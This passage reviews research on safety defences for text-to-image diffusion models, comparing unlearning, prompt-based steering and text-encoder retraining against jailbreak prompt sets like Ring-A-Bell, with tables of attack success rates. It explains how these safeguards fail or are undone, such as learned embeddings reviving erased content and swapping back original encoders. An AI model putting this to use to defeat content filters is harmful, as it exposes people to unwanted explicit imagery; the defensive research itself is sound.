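Steering is easy to combine with unlearning because it needs no training, and a hosted service can keep it switched on. However, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the combination often improves little on unlearning alone and sometimes does worse.

They started with DUO, which learns from pairs of pictures, at four strengths, where a smaller β means stronger erasure. They then added either Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting or SAFREE, which changes the embeddings of prompt words that are too close to a list of forbidden ones. The table shows the share of 95 ready-made Ring-A-Bell prompts that produced no nudity. The last two columns are for their repaired version.

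| β | DUO alone | With Safe Latent Diffusion | With SAFREE | Safe Latent Diffusion, repaired | SAFREE, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 89.7% | 94.7% | 93.7% | 100% | 98.9% |
| 500 | 92.6% | 93.7% | 84.2% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| 1,000 | 71.6% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 98.9% | 95.8% |
| 2,000 | 44.2% | 48.4% | 56.8% | 93.7% | 94.7% |

The reason, according to Shin and colleagues, is that steering depends on the words that unlearning has disabled. Safe Latent Diffusion subtracts

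μ · [ε_θ(zₜ, c_n, t) − ε_θ(zₜ, ∅, t)]

from the usual noise prediction, where c_n stands for the unwanted words and μ for the strength of the push. Suppose the original model predicts 0.5 for those words and 0.2 for the empty prompt. With μ = 5, the push away from nudity is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. If the unlearned model predicts 0.22 for the same words, the push shrinks to 0.1, even though other inputs can still bring nudity back.

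The result could be worse with ESD, though Shin and colleagues didn't test it. ESD trains the prediction for "nudity" past the prediction for the blank prompt, to −0.1 in the earlier example. The bracket is then −0.3, so subtracting it pushes the image towards nudity.

Their explanation fits Safe Latent Diffusion better than SAFREE, which edits the prompt before it reaches the denoiser. It may be incomplete even for Safe Latent Diffusion. In *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Ring-A-Bell succeeded 97.20% of the time against the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion on the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 98.13% with no defence. Since Safe Latent Diffusion barely stops these prompts on an ordinary model, it can't be expected to add much to an unlearned one.

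Combining unlearning with Safe Latent Diffusion sometimes greatly reduced violent images. Shin and colleagues used 150 I2P prompts that Q16 rates as very likely to give inappropriate pictures. With the weakest erasure (β = 2,000), adding Safe Latent Diffusion raised the share of safe images from 18.7% to 58.0%. With the strongest (β = 250), it lowered the share from 60.7% to 56.0%. This pattern supports their explanation, since weak unlearning leaves the words with most of their old effect.

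The repair replaces the list of words with a learned embedding. The software searches for the embedding that best makes the unlearned model reproduce a set of harmful pictures, 77 for nudity and 150 for violence. The learned-embedding attack uses the same technique. The embedding represents what the model can still draw, so steering again has something to direct the model away from. Finding it takes about 15 minutes per model. An embedding from the β = 500 model also worked on the other three, where at least 90.5% of the nudity prompts gave safe images.

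The repair makes the pictures less like the original model's. For nudity at β = 500, a similarity score with a maximum of 1 fell from 0.70 for DUO alone to 0.56 with either repaired method. Some of that drop is unavoidable if the original picture was a nude. Shin and colleagues don't report FID or CLIP scores on everyday prompts, so it is unclear how much the repair worsens images for ordinary users.

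The repair also suits hosted services much better than open models. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a harmful picture when given the learned embedding as a prompt. A developer who published the embedding along with the weights would give users a working attack.

### Newer architectures

Many defences designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4 don't fit newer models. UCE edits the cross-attention layers, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev process text and image together in joint attention layers. They also encode prompts with T5-XXL, a much larger language model, alongside two CLIP encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.5-large and one in FLUX.1-dev. If a defence retrains only a CLIP encoder, harmful prompts can still influence the image through T5.

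Text Encoder Alignment, or TEA, the method that Farashah and colleagues propose, retrains every text encoder and leaves the denoiser alone. Its training is adversarial in a different sense from AdvUnlearn's, because the opponent is a small classifier and no attack prompts are involved. A language model wrote 50 explicit prompts and five harmless versions of each. The classifier learns to tell the encoder's output for explicit prompts from its output for harmless ones, and the encoder learns to fool it by minimising

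λ₁ · average of −log(1 − D(h)) + λ₂ · average of [1 − cos(a_new, a_old)]

D(h) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the word embedding h comes from an explicit prompt, and a_old and a_new are the embeddings of a harmless prompt's words before and after training. If D(h) is 0.9, that word contributes 2.30 to the first average. If training lowers D(h) to 0.5, where the classifier rates explicit and harmless as equally likely, the word contributes 0.69. The second average keeps the embeddings of harmless prompts close to their original values.

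Farashah and colleagues prove a limit on how much more likely explicit prompts are than harmless ones to produce nudity. The limit is the difference between the rates at which the best possible classifier flags the two kinds of prompt. If it flags 90% of explicit prompts and 10% of harmless ones, the chance of nudity can differ by up to 80 percentage points. If it flags 52% and 48%, the limit is 4 points. The proof covers prompts like those in the training set, so it offers no guarantee against an adversarial prompt that looks like neither kind.

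The classifier has to examine every word because words such as "woman" and "forest" carry traces of "nude" when they follow it. The same problem led to MACE. When Farashah and colleagues trained the classifier only on the words that name nudity, 28.30% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 1.20% for the full method.

The table gives the average attack success rate over ready-made prompts from MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D, scored by NudeNet.

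| Defence | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5-large | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.58% | 42.79% | 66.24% |
| SAFREE | 55.58% | 25.10% | Not tested |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.38% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DES | 1.18% | 24.86% | 31.78% |
| TEA | 1.14% | 7.49% | 24.51% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DES was as good as TEA and far ahead of SAFREE, but on Stable Diffusion 3.5 it was only level with SAFREE. A defence that looks nearly perfect on an older model can therefore lose most of its lead on a newer one. Tuning may explain some of the gap, because DES also did less damage on Stable Diffusion 3.5, with a CLIP score of 32.12 against 31.13 for TEA and 32.25 for the original model. AdvUnlearn has no results on the newer models, so it is unclear whether generating attacks during training keeps its advantage on a transformer.

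TEA takes about 5 seconds to train on Stable Diffusion 1.4, DES about 90 seconds and AdvUnlearn about 15 hours, according to the same paper. None of the three slows image generation, while Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE make it take about 1.5 times as long.

Farashah and colleagues did no new training for FLUX.1-dev. They reused the CLIP and T5 encoders they had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5, as Zhang and colleagues did with AdvUnlearn's encoder on older models. The protection only partly carried over. NudeNet seemed to be counting clothed people as nude, so Farashah's team scored the same pictures again with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge safety.

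| Attack prompts | No defence, NudeNet | No defence, LlavaGuard | TEA, NudeNet | TEA, LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.90% | 11.50% | 12.20% | 0.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.15% | 46.84% | 48.10% | 16.46% |
| P4D | 58.68% | 20.66% | 13.22% | 0.83% |

TEA helped on both measures, but how unsafe undefended FLUX appears depends heavily on the detector, as it did in Azam and colleagues' tests of the model. Farashah and colleagues suggest that FLUX's realistic skin may trigger a detector that looks for body parts. They give LlavaGuard scores only for TEA and the undefended model, so DES's ranking on FLUX is based only on NudeNet.

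DES's developers also reported much better results on FLUX.1 than Farashah and colleagues did. The Ring-A-Bell attack succeeded against DES 11.21% of the time in the developers' test and 65.82% of the time in the other. Older weight edits can do badly on FLUX whichever detector is used, as ESD did in Azam and colleagues' tests.

The studies of further training used even older models, with Liu and Zhang using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Abdalla and colleagues using 1.5. Farashah and colleagues exclude attackers who change the weights. On an open model, such an attacker wouldn't even need to train anything, because putting the original text encoders back removes TEA, as it does AdvUnlearn.
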